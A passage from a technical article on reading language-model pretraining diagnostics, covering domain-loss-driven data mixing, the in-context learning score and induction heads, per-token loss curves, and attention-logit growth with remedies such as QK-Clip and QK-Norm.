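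The study supports the idea that a steadily falling loss can hide the acquisition of separate skills, but because it measured accuracy rather than domain loss, it does not show that splitting the loss by source would reveal them. Such a split would probably miss many of them. For example, a new skill that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand lowers the domain loss by 0.002 nats, which is about the standard error of the 500-sequence validation set in the earlier example.

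The usual domains may also be the wrong groups to look at. In *Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) define a skill by its loss. Each skill has an associated set of texts, and training on some of them lowers the loss on the rest. One skill supports another if training on both, in equal parts, takes no more data to learn the second than training on the second alone. The researchers then tested whether ordinary labels divide data into skills with a useful structure. When they divided legal texts by source, only 3.9% of the possible support links between groups existed, so the groups were almost independent. When they divided a set of instructions by type, 97.4% existed, so the division was hardly more informative than a random one. For task categories in a third dataset, the figure was 42.7%.

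Tracking the loss on individual texts was more informative. On a synthetic reasoning problem with known skills, Chen and colleagues grouped examples by how their losses changed over ten training runs. This recovered the right skill for 61% of examples, compared with at most 39% when grouping by text content. At least in a toy problem, then, loss curves contain information about skills that averaging over a whole source can destroy.

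In the short annealing runs mentioned earlier, Marin's team took a mostly trained model and decayed its learning rate quickly on a mixture of 70% ordinary pretraining data and 30% data from a high-quality source, such as Wikipedia or scientific papers. Loss fell on held-out text similar to the high-quality source, but task scores were generally worse than those of a control run that used only the ordinary data.

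The team's explanation is that models learn to follow examples in a prompt from exercises, quizzes and multiple-choice questions, which are common on the ordinary web but rare in papers and encyclopedias. To test this, the team replaced half of the high-quality portion with FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. Both loss and task scores improved in most runs. FLAN alone, at 30%, did worse than the control, so the benefit came from the combination. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because FLAN differs from encyclopedias in more than its format.

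In these runs, domain loss correctly showed that the model had become better at predicting text like Wikipedia. It would have been a mistake to expect that improvement to carry over to tests in another format. In a preliminary analysis, Magnusson and colleagues found that loss on some Paloma sources correlates with better scores on certain downstream tasks, while on other sources the correlation is reversed. They advise against picking the domains that correlate with a favourite task and then optimizing for them.

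### Using domain loss to choose the data

Some training systems respond to domain losses automatically. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, distinguishes static mixing, which fixes each domain's share before training, from dynamic mixing, which changes the shares during training, often in response to losses. Losses are hard to act on because a high loss may mean either that the model has much to learn from a domain or that the text is inherently unpredictable.

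Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, dealt with this by subtracting the loss of a reference model. They first trained a small model with 280 million parameters in the ordinary way, then a second one of the same size, called the proxy. At each step, the software calculated how far the proxy's loss on each token was above the reference model's, counted negative differences as zero, and averaged the result over each domain. If λᵢ is this excess loss for domain i, the weight αᵢ changes by the rule

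αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(η λᵢ), then rescale so that the weights add up to one

with the step size η set to 1. The software also mixed in a very small equal share for every domain so that no weight could reach zero. If one domain has an excess of 0.3 nats and another 0.1, their ratio grows by a factor of 1.22 per step, or more than sevenfold in ten steps. Such a rule can swing quickly, so the researchers averaged the weights over the whole proxy run and used the averages to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

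The results made the approach popular. On the Pile, average accuracy on five question-answering and completion tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points. The large model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and training the two small models took 8% of the compute used to train the large one. The share of Pile-CC, a collection of web text, rose from 11% to 61%, while that of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Yet held-out loss improved in all 22 domains, including those that lost most of their share. The weights were less stable than the results. A 1-billion-parameter proxy put the most extra weight on a different web collection, so the weights depend on the proxy as well as the data.

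Xia and colleagues applied the same kind of rule during the main run. They had pruned a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and wanted to restore its performance with further training. For each domain, they estimated the loss that a model of the smaller size would reach if trained from scratch. At regular intervals, they measured the domain's held-out loss and multiplied its share of the training data by the exponential of the gap between that loss and the target. When they instead kept the original proportions after pruning, the further-trained model was better than its target on code from GitHub but considerably worse on C4. Pruning had preserved some kinds of knowledge more than others, which the total loss would not have shown.

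Another approach needs no reference. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) treats the choice of domain as a bandit problem. The software samples from a domain, records the training loss as the reward, and gradually favours domains with higher losses while still trying the others. Because the loss is already available, this added only 0.000007% to training time. However, a high loss still doesn't distinguish text the model can learn from text that is inherently unpredictable.

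Later rules refined the signal. *Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024) fits a curve to each domain's loss during the run to estimate how much further it can fall, and averages over time to keep noise from driving the mixture. *Velocitune*, as the survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, divides the remaining gap to the target by the gap at the start. An invented example shows how much the choice matters:

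| Domain | Loss at start | Loss now | Target | Gap left | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Code | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Informal posts | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0% |

A rule based on the current loss would favour informal posts, where the model cannot improve further. A rule based on the gap would favour web text, and one based on the share of the gap would favour code.

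*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) instead gives high-loss domains less influence. Its method, LARE, leaves data sampling unchanged and multiplies each domain's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of that loss's running average. A domain with four times the average loss of another gets half the weight. In a test on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, LARE's weights settled near those covered by a separate series of runs, and its final result was competitive with one of the fixed settings. The method avoids a separate search for weights, but the test involved only two domains.

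Domain losses become harder to interpret when they are used to adjust the data mixture or the loss weights during training. A domain's loss may fall simply because the controller supplied more text from that domain, and the total loss changes with the mixture even if the model does not. When losses are reweighted, the optimizer no longer minimizes the average loss on the data. LARE therefore tracks the unweighted losses, and a developer would need to log both these and the weights to diagnose such a run.

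### How much the steering helps

Later work has not reliably reproduced the early gains. *Aioli* (2024) used models with 160 million parameters to compare several mixing methods with stratified sampling, which takes equal amounts of data from each domain. Each earlier method did worse than equal sampling on at least one of six datasets, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity, even though they used extra training runs. The paper's own method beat equal sampling on all six, but by an average of only 0.27 points.

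Dynamic methods have done better in more recent comparisons. *DataFlex* (2026) tested DoReMi and online mixing against the natural proportions of the SlimPajama dataset, on about 6 and 30 billion tokens. Both methods scored higher on MMLU at both sizes, and in the longer runs the fixed mixture no longer had the lowest loss in any domain. But DoReMi favoured domains that were already large, while online mixing favoured small ones such as books, arXiv papers and StackExchange. If such different mixtures both beat the baseline, the natural proportions may just have been easy to improve on. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that either method's loss signal identified which data would improve the model.

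Other work relies less on the current loss. *TiKMiX* (2025) estimates how much each domain's data influences the model's performance, and reports that one version of the method improved performance by an average of 2% across nine benchmarks. *RegMix-D* (2026) trains small models on many mixtures and fits a regression to their entire loss curves. The regression can then be used to plan the mixture schedule in advance or to adjust it based on the losses observed in the main run.

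*Olmix* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, examined the design choices behind mixing methods and found that many lacked justification or consensus. It also addresses a problem most methods ignore: developers keep adding, removing and splitting datasets while they prepare a model. Over five such changes, reusing parts of the earlier mixture matched a full recomputation with 74% less compute, and improved downstream results by 11.6% over training without mixing. This is good evidence for choosing the proportions carefully, but it doesn't show that a controller should keep changing them during the run in response to domain loss. Support for that is still limited mainly to small models and short runs.

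## What does loss split by token type or position show?

Developers can also split loss by a token's position in the text or by its type, such as a repeated name or the end of a common phrase. These groups cut across domains, since names recur in both novels and code, and they correspond more closely to individual skills than domains do. The best-supported link between a loss measurement and a new mechanism inside the network comes from comparing loss at two positions.

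### The in-context learning score

A model usually predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, because it has more text to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this advantage with a simple difference:

in-context learning score = L₅₀₀ − L₅₀

Here L₅₀₀ and L₅₀ are the average losses on the 500th and 50th tokens of many sequences. If they are 2.6 and 3.0 nats, the score is −0.4 nats. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens of context.

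Early in training, loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the gap grew to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. The total loss also fell faster during this window, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. Only one-layer models showed neither change.

Training already produces a loss at every position, so the score needs almost no extra computation, but it is noisy because it uses only two positions per sequence. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, a score from 1,000 sequences has a standard error of √2 × 3 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.13 nats, which is half the size of the shift. Averaging over neighbouring positions, such as tokens 450 to 550, would reduce the noise. If a run packs several documents into one sequence, the software should count positions from the start of each document,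 because the 500th token of the sequence may be near the start of a new document.

### How induction heads shift the score

Olsson and colleagues attribute the shift to induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has already added information about the preceding token to each token's residual stream, so the vector for the start of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current "Mrs" that matches this record, so it attends to the start of "Dursley" and raises that token's output logit. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, which explains why one-layer models never formed it.

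To find such heads, the researchers ran the models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized phrases cannot help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and raises that token's logit. Heads that qualified appeared in the same window as the shift in the score. Copying helps more at position 500 than at position 50 because more of the text's names and phrases have already occurred.

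The new mechanism made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the loss on the end of "Dursleys" fell, but the loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A rising loss on some tokens can therefore be a side effect of a useful skill.

The dates alone prove little here, because learning-rate warm-up in the small models lasted 1.5 billion tokens and overlapped with their shift, at about 1 to 3 billion. A change to the architecture gave a better test. In this "smeared key" design, each head can mix the key of a token with the key of the one before it:

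kⱼ′ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The head learns the number α, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. This lets a single layer match on the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models did go through the shift, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The training setup was otherwise the same, so the schedule alone cannot explain the timing.

Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models, a procedure called ablation, and measured the score again. How much they could establish depended on the size of the model:

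| Models | Snapshots per run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 layers, attention only | 200 | Almost all in-context learning came from induction heads |
| 1 to 6 layers, with feed-forward blocks | 200 | Ablation lowered the score, but interactions with the other blocks obscure how much the heads contribute |
| 13 million to 13 billion parameters | 14 or 15 | Heads and score changed together; no full ablations |

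For the large models, other mechanisms that combine several layers may have formed at the same time and produced part of the shift. Later ablations partly address this uncertainty. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. The ablations used fully trained models on an artificial task, so they support the role of the heads but not the explanation of the bump.

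Induction heads seem to last once they form. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) follows a model that grows deeper during training by duplicating its layers. Twelve of the final model's induction heads descended from only four heads in the original four-layer network. But it's still hard to predict when the heads will appear. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), it is unclear both when they emerge and which properties of language cause them to.

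After the shift, the score also stays the same if both losses fall by the same amount. If L₅₀ falls from 3.0 to 2.5 nats and L₅₀₀ from 2.6 to 2.1, the score is −0.4 both times, although the model has improved a great deal. Olsson and colleagues found a similar effect across model sizes. A two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters had about the same score, because most of the larger model's advantage arises within the first ten tokens. A log should therefore include both losses as well as their difference.

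### What comes before copying

Before a model copies from its context, it learns which tokens commonly follow each other. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this in a two-layer, attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. Their bigram score compares the model's predictions with a table of word pairs instead of the token that actually followed:

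B = −Σ q(t′ | t) ln p(t′ | context)

The sum runs over every possible next token t′, and q is how often t′ followed the current token t in the training data. The score reached its minimum around step 900, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. By then the model was predicting largely from the current token.

For longer phrases, the researchers took 1,000 common sequences of n tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux", and divided the model's loss at position n of ordinary text by its loss on the last token of these sequences. This ratio controls for general improvement because it stays the same if both losses halve, but doubles if only the loss on the common sequences halves. For sequences of three and four tokens, the ratio rose strongly between steps 900 and 6,500.

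Heads that attend to the previous token strengthened next, from step 6,500. Induction heads followed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, as the in-context learning score dropped. The heads that became induction heads had begun to read the outputs of the earlier heads before step 6,500, when neither the attention patterns nor the predictions had visibly changed. Loss on the right tokens may therefore reveal a mechanism only after it starts working.

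Hoogland and colleagues placed the stage boundaries where the local learning coefficient levelled off, rather than using the token scores. This coefficient is lower when there are more ways to change the weights slightly without changing the loss. The exact boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing and how flat a curve must be to count as level. But all five seeds passed through the first four stages, and the token scores provide a way to interpret those stages that doesn't depend on the coefficient.

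Theory also gives a reason to expect pauses between such stages. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) shows that in a simplified transformer, the gradient is close to zero when the model predicts from fewer preceding tokens than the task requires. Training can therefore linger at such a solution before it moves to a better one. The proof applies in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights, so it may explain why the pauses occur but does not predict how long they last.

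### Individual tokens

The average loss for a group such as "the 500th token in each sequence" still combines very different predictions. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) measured the loss on individual tokens. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different initial weights and data orders, and each run lasted a million steps (33 billion tokens). At 222 checkpoints per run, they recorded the loss on each of the same million tokens of unseen text, ten from each of 100,000 sequences.

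The models again began with simple statistics. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens they generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. The resemblance between their predictions and plain token frequencies peaked at around step 1,000. Their resemblance to statistics for sequences of two, three, four and five tokens peaked later, in that order.

While the average loss fell smoothly, the loss on many individual tokens rose and fell suddenly, often at similar points in all five runs. A typical token's loss curve was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Since each run saw the data in a different order, a particular batch cannot explain these shared movements. Some things may become learnable only after the model has learned others, which would fit this pattern. As in the Pythia runs, a shared learning-rate schedule could still have influenced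 the timing. Only one run had a small temporary rise in loss at around step 500,000, which is more typical of optimization noise.

Chang and colleagues found that token frequency was the best predictor of when a model learned a token. They fitted a smooth curve to each token's loss and recorded when the curve first fell halfway from chance to its minimum. Frequency explained 76% of the variation in the logarithm of that time, with common tokens learned earlier. It explained only 8% of the variation in what they call forgettability, the sum of all the rises in the fitted curve. Adding the token's probability given the previous four tokens raised the explained variation in forgettability to 23%. Predictions that conflict with common phrases seem especially likely to get worse at some point.

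Many of these losses recover. Among 269 tokens with high forgettability but a very low final loss, 92% had a sudden rise in loss of more than 2.5 bits (1.7 nats) that later reversed. An early fall in loss can also mislead. Of 122 tokens that seemed to be learned very early despite being very unlikely after the preceding four tokens, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%. They reached their halfway point early only because they had so little progress to make.

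### How an average hides steps

Suppose the tokens fall into equal groups, each of which depends on a different skill. When the model acquires a skill, the loss on that group drops at once from 5 nats to 3. If the drops are evenly spaced over 10,000 steps, the average loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 over that period.

| Number of groups | Drop in the average each time | Steps between drops |
|---|---|---|
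| 1 | 2 nats | n/a |
| 10 | 0.2 nats | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 nats | 10 |

With ten groups, the average loss falls in visible steps. With a thousand, each step is 0.002 nats, half the batch noise in the earlier example with 8,192 sequences, so the curve looks like a straight slope even though the model still learns each skill suddenly. If a hundred of the thousand groups dropped together, the average would fall by 0.2 nats and the step would be visible again. This is probably why induction heads produce a bump, since copying affects repeated text of every kind.

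Many tokens depend on several skills, so plotting each token's loss separately may not recover the steps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore also splits the loss by direction of movement in weight space. If movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.5 nats while movement in another raises it by 0.4, the ordinary curve shows a fall of only 0.1.

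Their method, POLCA, first looks for directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and adds new ones at successive checkpoints. For a token x and a direction b, it then estimates the change in loss between two checkpoints:

ΔL_b(x) ≈ (b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ) + ½ λ (b · Δθ)²

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the token's loss, Δθ is the change in the weights, and λ is the curvature of the token's loss along b, which the method approximates. Adding up the changes gives one curve per token and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups tokens with similarly shaped curves.

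One test used a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but not the cases in which the model has to carry a one. At most 51% of a cluster involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best cluster with POLCA. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the clusters matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

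The correct labels were known in the arithmetic test, so its result shows that a skill can be invisible in ordinary loss curves. The 97% is a maximum, though, and POLCA has more chances to produce one very pure cluster because it clusters the tokens again for every direction. The English evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the final labels after inspecting the clusters. The method also discards directions that raise the average loss, and it discards tokens whose loss rises along a given direction, which on average were more than half of the tokens in the English test. This makes it better suited to finding what a model gained than to finding damage.

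### When gains and losses cancel

A loss curve can also flatten while the model's predictions are still changing a lot. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and found that the loss begins to fall much more slowly early in training, typically after about 5,000 steps. On logarithmic axes, the curve resembles two straight lines joined at a bend. The loss curves of published OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters have a similar bend.

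To explain the bend, the researchers measured how far changes on individual tokens cancel. If Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i, their measure of interference is

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| ÷ Σ |Δℓᵢ|

If two tokens each improve by 1 nat and two others each get worse by 0.5, the changes add up to −1 while their sizes add up to 3, so D is 0.67. A value of 0 means that all tokens move in the same direction, and 1 means that gains and losses cancel completely. With M as the average size of a token's change, the change in the total loss is

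|ΔL| = M (1 − D)

During the bend, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so the change in total loss shrank by a factor of 15, from 0.375 to 0.025 nats. The fall in M, meaning smaller changes on individual tokens, accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the rise in D, meaning more cancellation between tokens, accounts for a factor of 10. Mircea and colleagues call this cancellation zero-sum learning and trace it to gradients that point in opposite directions for different tokens.

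The name slightly overstates the result, since the model still improves overall when D is 0.95. A high D also doesn't prove that the model is trading one skill for another, because jitter in the weights also makes predictions better on some tokens and worse on others. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing each step t with step 2t. They found less cancellation over longer intervals, as expected if some of the changes are temporary. They also suggest that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model reached its bend later than the smaller one because its warm-up lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000.

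### Reasons for doubt

If chance produced a sudden drop in 0.1% of a million token curves, a thousand curves would show one, and a person could probably invent a plausible label for a few of them. People can also invent explanations for the phases into which hidden-state models divide whole runs. One safeguard is to define the group of tokens in advance, as with the 500th token or a fixed list of common phrases. Another is to select a group in one run and test it in a run with a new seed. Chang and colleagues found curves that recurred across runs, so such a test can succeed, at least for small models.

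The choice of measurement can also make gradual progress look abrupt. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the correct one's logit exceeds the other's by m. The loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If m rises steadily from −5 to 5, the loss falls by 4.3 nats in the first half and by 0.7 in the second. The curve bends in the middle although the logits change at a constant rate. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope increases most, but even a gentle curve has such a point. Their finding that 35.5% of POLCA clusters had late breakthroughs, compared with none for ordinary loss, is therefore better evidence about the timing of changes than about their suddenness.

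For induction heads, there is fairly good evidence against this doubt. Olsson and colleagues tried other pairs of positions and plotted how quickly loss falls with token position. Before the shift, loss largely stopped falling around token 50, but afterwards it kept falling past that point. That change doesn't depend on the choice of the 500th token, and the prefix-matching scores changed at the same time.

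There is much less evidence from large runs. The larger models in that study had snapshots only at steps that were powers of two, including those at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so most of the transition falls between two neighbouring snapshots. Live logs can miss early changes too. In *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?*, Stella Biderman, who posts as BlancheMinerva, explains that she logged the first loss value of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, at step 300. By then it had seen nearly a billion tokens and had passed two early bends familiar from smaller models. In Marin's 8-billion-parameter run, the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would fall between about steps 600 and 1,200, within the first 0.05% of training. Even if the shift is as regular as it seems, it gives no information about the rest of the run.

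Collecting better evidence would take little storage, since the losses on 10,000 fixed validation tokens take up only 40 kilobytes per evaluation at four bytes each. A developer who stored them frequently from the first step could calculate D during the run and later test groups of tokens that nobody had thought of when training began.

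## Do attention logits and attention entropy warn of failure?

Induction heads are useful because they concentrate their attention on one earlier token. In some failing runs, attention is just as concentrated while the loss diverges, meaning it rises and doesn't come back down. Developers can track this concentration with the maximum attention logit, the largest score that a head gives to any pair of tokens. They can also track the attention entropy, averaged over the tokens of a sequence, which is low when attention is concentrated.

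### How the two are linked

A head's weights are proportional to the exponentials of its logits, so the gaps between the logits determine how concentrated the attention is. Suppose a token can attend to 4,096 keys and puts 99% of its weight on one of them. If the other 4,095 logits are equal and lie Δ below the largest, then

1 ÷ (1 + 4,095 e^(−Δ)) = 0.99

Δ = ln(99 × 4,095) ≈ 12.9

If the other logits are unequal, the lowest of them must be even lower, so the logits span at least 12.9. The entropy in this example is 0.14 nats, compared with 8.3 nats for uniform attention.

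A wide range of logits doesn't guarantee low entropy. If half the keys have a logit of 100 and the other half a logit of 0, the entropy is still 7.6 nats. The largest logit is even less informative by itself, because adding the same number to all of a token's logits leaves its attention weights unchanged. If every logit were 1,000, attention would be even. For this reason, Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, subtracts each token's mean logit before looking for patterns.

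### Why logits grow

A logit depends on the lengths of the query and the key and on the angle θ between them:

s = |q| |k| cos θ ÷ √d

If a query and key both double in length, their attention logit quadruples. The two lengths also reinforce each other, because the gradient of the logit with respect to each vector is proportional to the other vector. When a higher logit would lower the loss, a long key gives the query a large gradient, and the lengthened query then gives the key a large gradient.

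The softmax should slow this growth, because the gradient through an attention weight a is proportional to a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 when the weight is one half to about 0.01 when it is 99%. But AdamW divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size, so a gradient that shrinks gradually can still produce updates of nearly the same size.

Large logits also lose precision. Bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in training, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so its values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart. Rounding a logit in that range can move it by as much as 2, which changes that key's attention weight relative to another key's by a factor of up to 7.4. Near 10,000, the values are 64 apart. Attention kernels usually add up the scores in 32 bits, which avoids this rounding. But the queries and keys are often in bfloat16, and the same relative error in them causes a larger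 absolute error in a larger logit.

### Evidence from 2023

A measurement can move at the same time as a failure (correlation), move before it (precedence), or be part of the mechanism, so that changing it changes the outcome (cause). A measurement that moves before a failure is enough for an alarm, but a remedy has to act on a cause.

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) coined the term "entropy collapse" in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, which applies attention to image patches, the entropy of all its attention layers fell to near zero and training diverged. They found the same combination in speech recognition and machine translation. Collapse and instability were correlated in these runs, but they appeared together, so collapse gave no advance warning.

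In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether larger logits cause instability by suddenly multiplying all the attention logits of a vision transformer by ten. When they did this during warm-up, at epoch 10 of 100, the entropy of the first block dropped sharply, the curvature of the loss exceeded the level at which AdamW remains stable, and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the same change lowered the entropy less, and the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. Larger logits can therefore cause instability, at least early in the training of a vision model, although an abrupt tenfold jump is harsher than the gradual growth in a real run.

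Zhai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the entropy of a token's attention:

H ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ √(T(T − 1)) β ÷ (1 + (T − 1)β)

β = exp(−σ √(T ÷ (T − 1)))

Here T is the number of tokens, X is the matrix of input vectors, and σ is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of the product of the key and query weight matrices, multiplied by the spectral norm of XXᵀ. The entropy equals the bound when one logit is high and all the others are equal, as in the example with 4,096 keys. With 4,096 keys, the bound is 8.2 nats at σ = 5, 0.14 at σ = 12.9 and 0.0002 at σ = 20.

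A high σ makes a collapse possible but not certain. The bound is also too loose to use for setting an alarm threshold. If the input vectors have 1,000 coordinates with a typical size of 1, the norm of XXᵀ alone is at least 1,000, even in a healthy network.

The bound did motivate a remedy, called σReparam. It divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies it by a learned number γ:

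Ŵ = (γ ÷ σ(W)) W

In a test of eight training configurations for a vision transformer, the original model diverged in seven. With σReparam, all eight converged, even without the usual normalization layers. Since the researchers applied it to every linear layer, the result doesn't isolate attention as the cause. Their language-modelling experiments, which are more relevant to pretraining, showed neither instability nor entropy collapse. The researchers suggest that collapse is less likely when each token can attend only to earlier ones.

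In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models at high learning rates and showed that attention can fail in language models too. They recorded the maximum attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000 of 100,000. Every run with a value above 10,000 diverged.

For each learning rate, they then fitted a curve to the maximum logit as a function of model size. The curve for a rate of 0.01 predicted that the maximum logit of a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000. They trained the model, and it diverged, with a maximum logit close to the predicted value. Because the prediction came before the run, this is good evidence that large logits precede divergence. However, it was only one prediction, and the threshold of 10,000 came from runs that had already failed. There may also be little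 time to act within a run, since readings taken much earlier than step 2,000 were uninformative, and much later the unstable runs had long since diverged.

Other signals may warn of some faults earlier. When Huang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the arithmetic of attention in one run, the spectra of the weight updates changed about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise.

Wortsman and colleagues also tested whether large logits raise the loss by forcing the queries and keys of a 10-million-parameter model to a chosen scale. The loss began to rise when the maximum logit was around 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers, which can predict only from the current token. In their ordinary runs, the logits grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because they became better aligned.

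The instability persisted when the researchers replaced the softmax with a function that treats each score separately. A head's weights then no longer have to add up to one, so entropy collapse cannot be necessary for this kind of failure, which makes logit growth the more basic of the two signals.

### QK-Clip

Interest in attention logits grew again with Muon, an optimizer that makes a weight matrix's update about equally strong in every direction. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes earlier findings that the maximum logit rose steadily, often almost linearly, until attention became too concentrated and gradients spiked.

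Moonshot AI addressed logit growth in Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025, by adding QK-Clip to Muon. After an update, the software looks for heads whose maximum logit S_h exceeds a threshold τ and calculates

γ_h = τ ÷ S_h

The standard version multiplies both the head's query weights and its key weights by √γ_h, which multiplies their product by γ_h. With a threshold of 100 and a maximum logit of 160, γ_h is 100/160 = 0.625, and each set of weights shrinks to 79% of its size. The maximum logit on the same text would then be 100.

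According to Huang and colleagues, Moonshot reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens of training with clipping, but that run can't show what would have happened without it. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training with and without clipping on a vision model for driving, and a threshold of 1,000 avoided the loss spikes that appeared without clipping. Capping the logits doesn't always prevent divergence, however. In *Musec* (2026), a small language model trained at a very high learning rate diverged with or without QK-Clip, but converged with a method that limits the spectrum of the updates.

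Motif, whose kernel supplies the maximum logits, found that clipping can itself damage a model. Its 80 query heads share 16 key heads, so each key serves five queries. In preliminary experiments with the equal split, clipping shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, and they eventually degenerated towards zero. The developers explain that the five queries push the key in partly conflicting directions, so the key recovers more slowly. With G queries per key, they now give the key a smaller share of the correction:

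r = 1 ÷ (1 + √G)

Clipping multiplies the main part of the key by γ_h^r and the matching part of the query by γ_h^(1−r). With five queries per key, r is 0.31, so halving a logit shrinks the key to 81% of its size and the query to 62%. An equal split would shrink both to 71%. When several queries that share a key need clipping, the key gets the strongest of their corrections. For the final stage of pretraining, with texts of up to 256,000 tokens, the developers raised the clipping threshold from 100 to 200.

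The maximum logit would not necessarily have revealed the shrinking keys, because clipping was keeping it near the threshold. Once QK-Clip is active, a developer learns more from how often it clips each head, from γ_h, and from the norms of the query and key weights. Each clip also produces a small step in those norms that does not come from learning.

### What QK-Norm hides

Many models, including Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, use QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. If each has d coordinates with a root mean square of 1, its length is √d, and the logit cannot exceed

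√d × √d ÷ √d = √d

For a head with 128 coordinates, logits are limited to between −11.3 and 11.3. That range of 22.6 is still wide enough for the head to put 99% of its weight on one of 4,096 keys. Most versions also multiply the normalized vectors by learned gains, which can raise the limit.

QK-Norm works well as a remedy. Wortsman and colleagues used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. But it also changes the meaning of the logit curve. The query and key weights can grow tenfold without changing the logits, because the normalization cancels the growth, so a flat curve is not evidence that those weights are stable. If the maximum logit rises, the cause must be the learned gains or closer alignment between queries and keys.

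This holds if the software normalizes each head separately. OLMo 3 instead normalizes the queries of all the heads in a layer as one vector, and does the same for the keys. With 32 heads of 128 coordinates, each of these two vectors has a length of 64. If one head accounted for the entire length of both, its logit could reach 64 × 64 ÷ √128, or 362, which is 32 times the limit for separate normalization.

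*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes something like this in a model trained with Muon. A few heads came to dominate, and the logits kept growing while the gradient norm spiked. When the developers applied QK-Norm to each head separately and left the other settings unchanged, the logits stayed bounded. This is good causal evidence that the form of QK-Norm contributed to the growth. The evidence that the growth caused the gradient spikes is weaker, because it shows only that the two occurred together. The developers kept layer-wise QK-Norm for their main experiments so that they could compare the results with OLMo 3. They still obtained a competitive model, so the growing logits evidently did not prevent successful training there.

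### How large is too large?

Some finished models have attention logits far above the usual clipping threshold. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a maximum logit of about 4,800 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model that works normally. Between 26 and 28 of its heads had logits above 100. During further training with three optimizers, the overall maximum changed by no more than 1%.

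| Maximum logit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Main clipping threshold in *Motif 3* | The optimizer scales the head down |
| About 1,000 | Small model with imposed logits, Wortsman and colleagues | Loss begins to get worse |
| About 4,800 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The model works normally |
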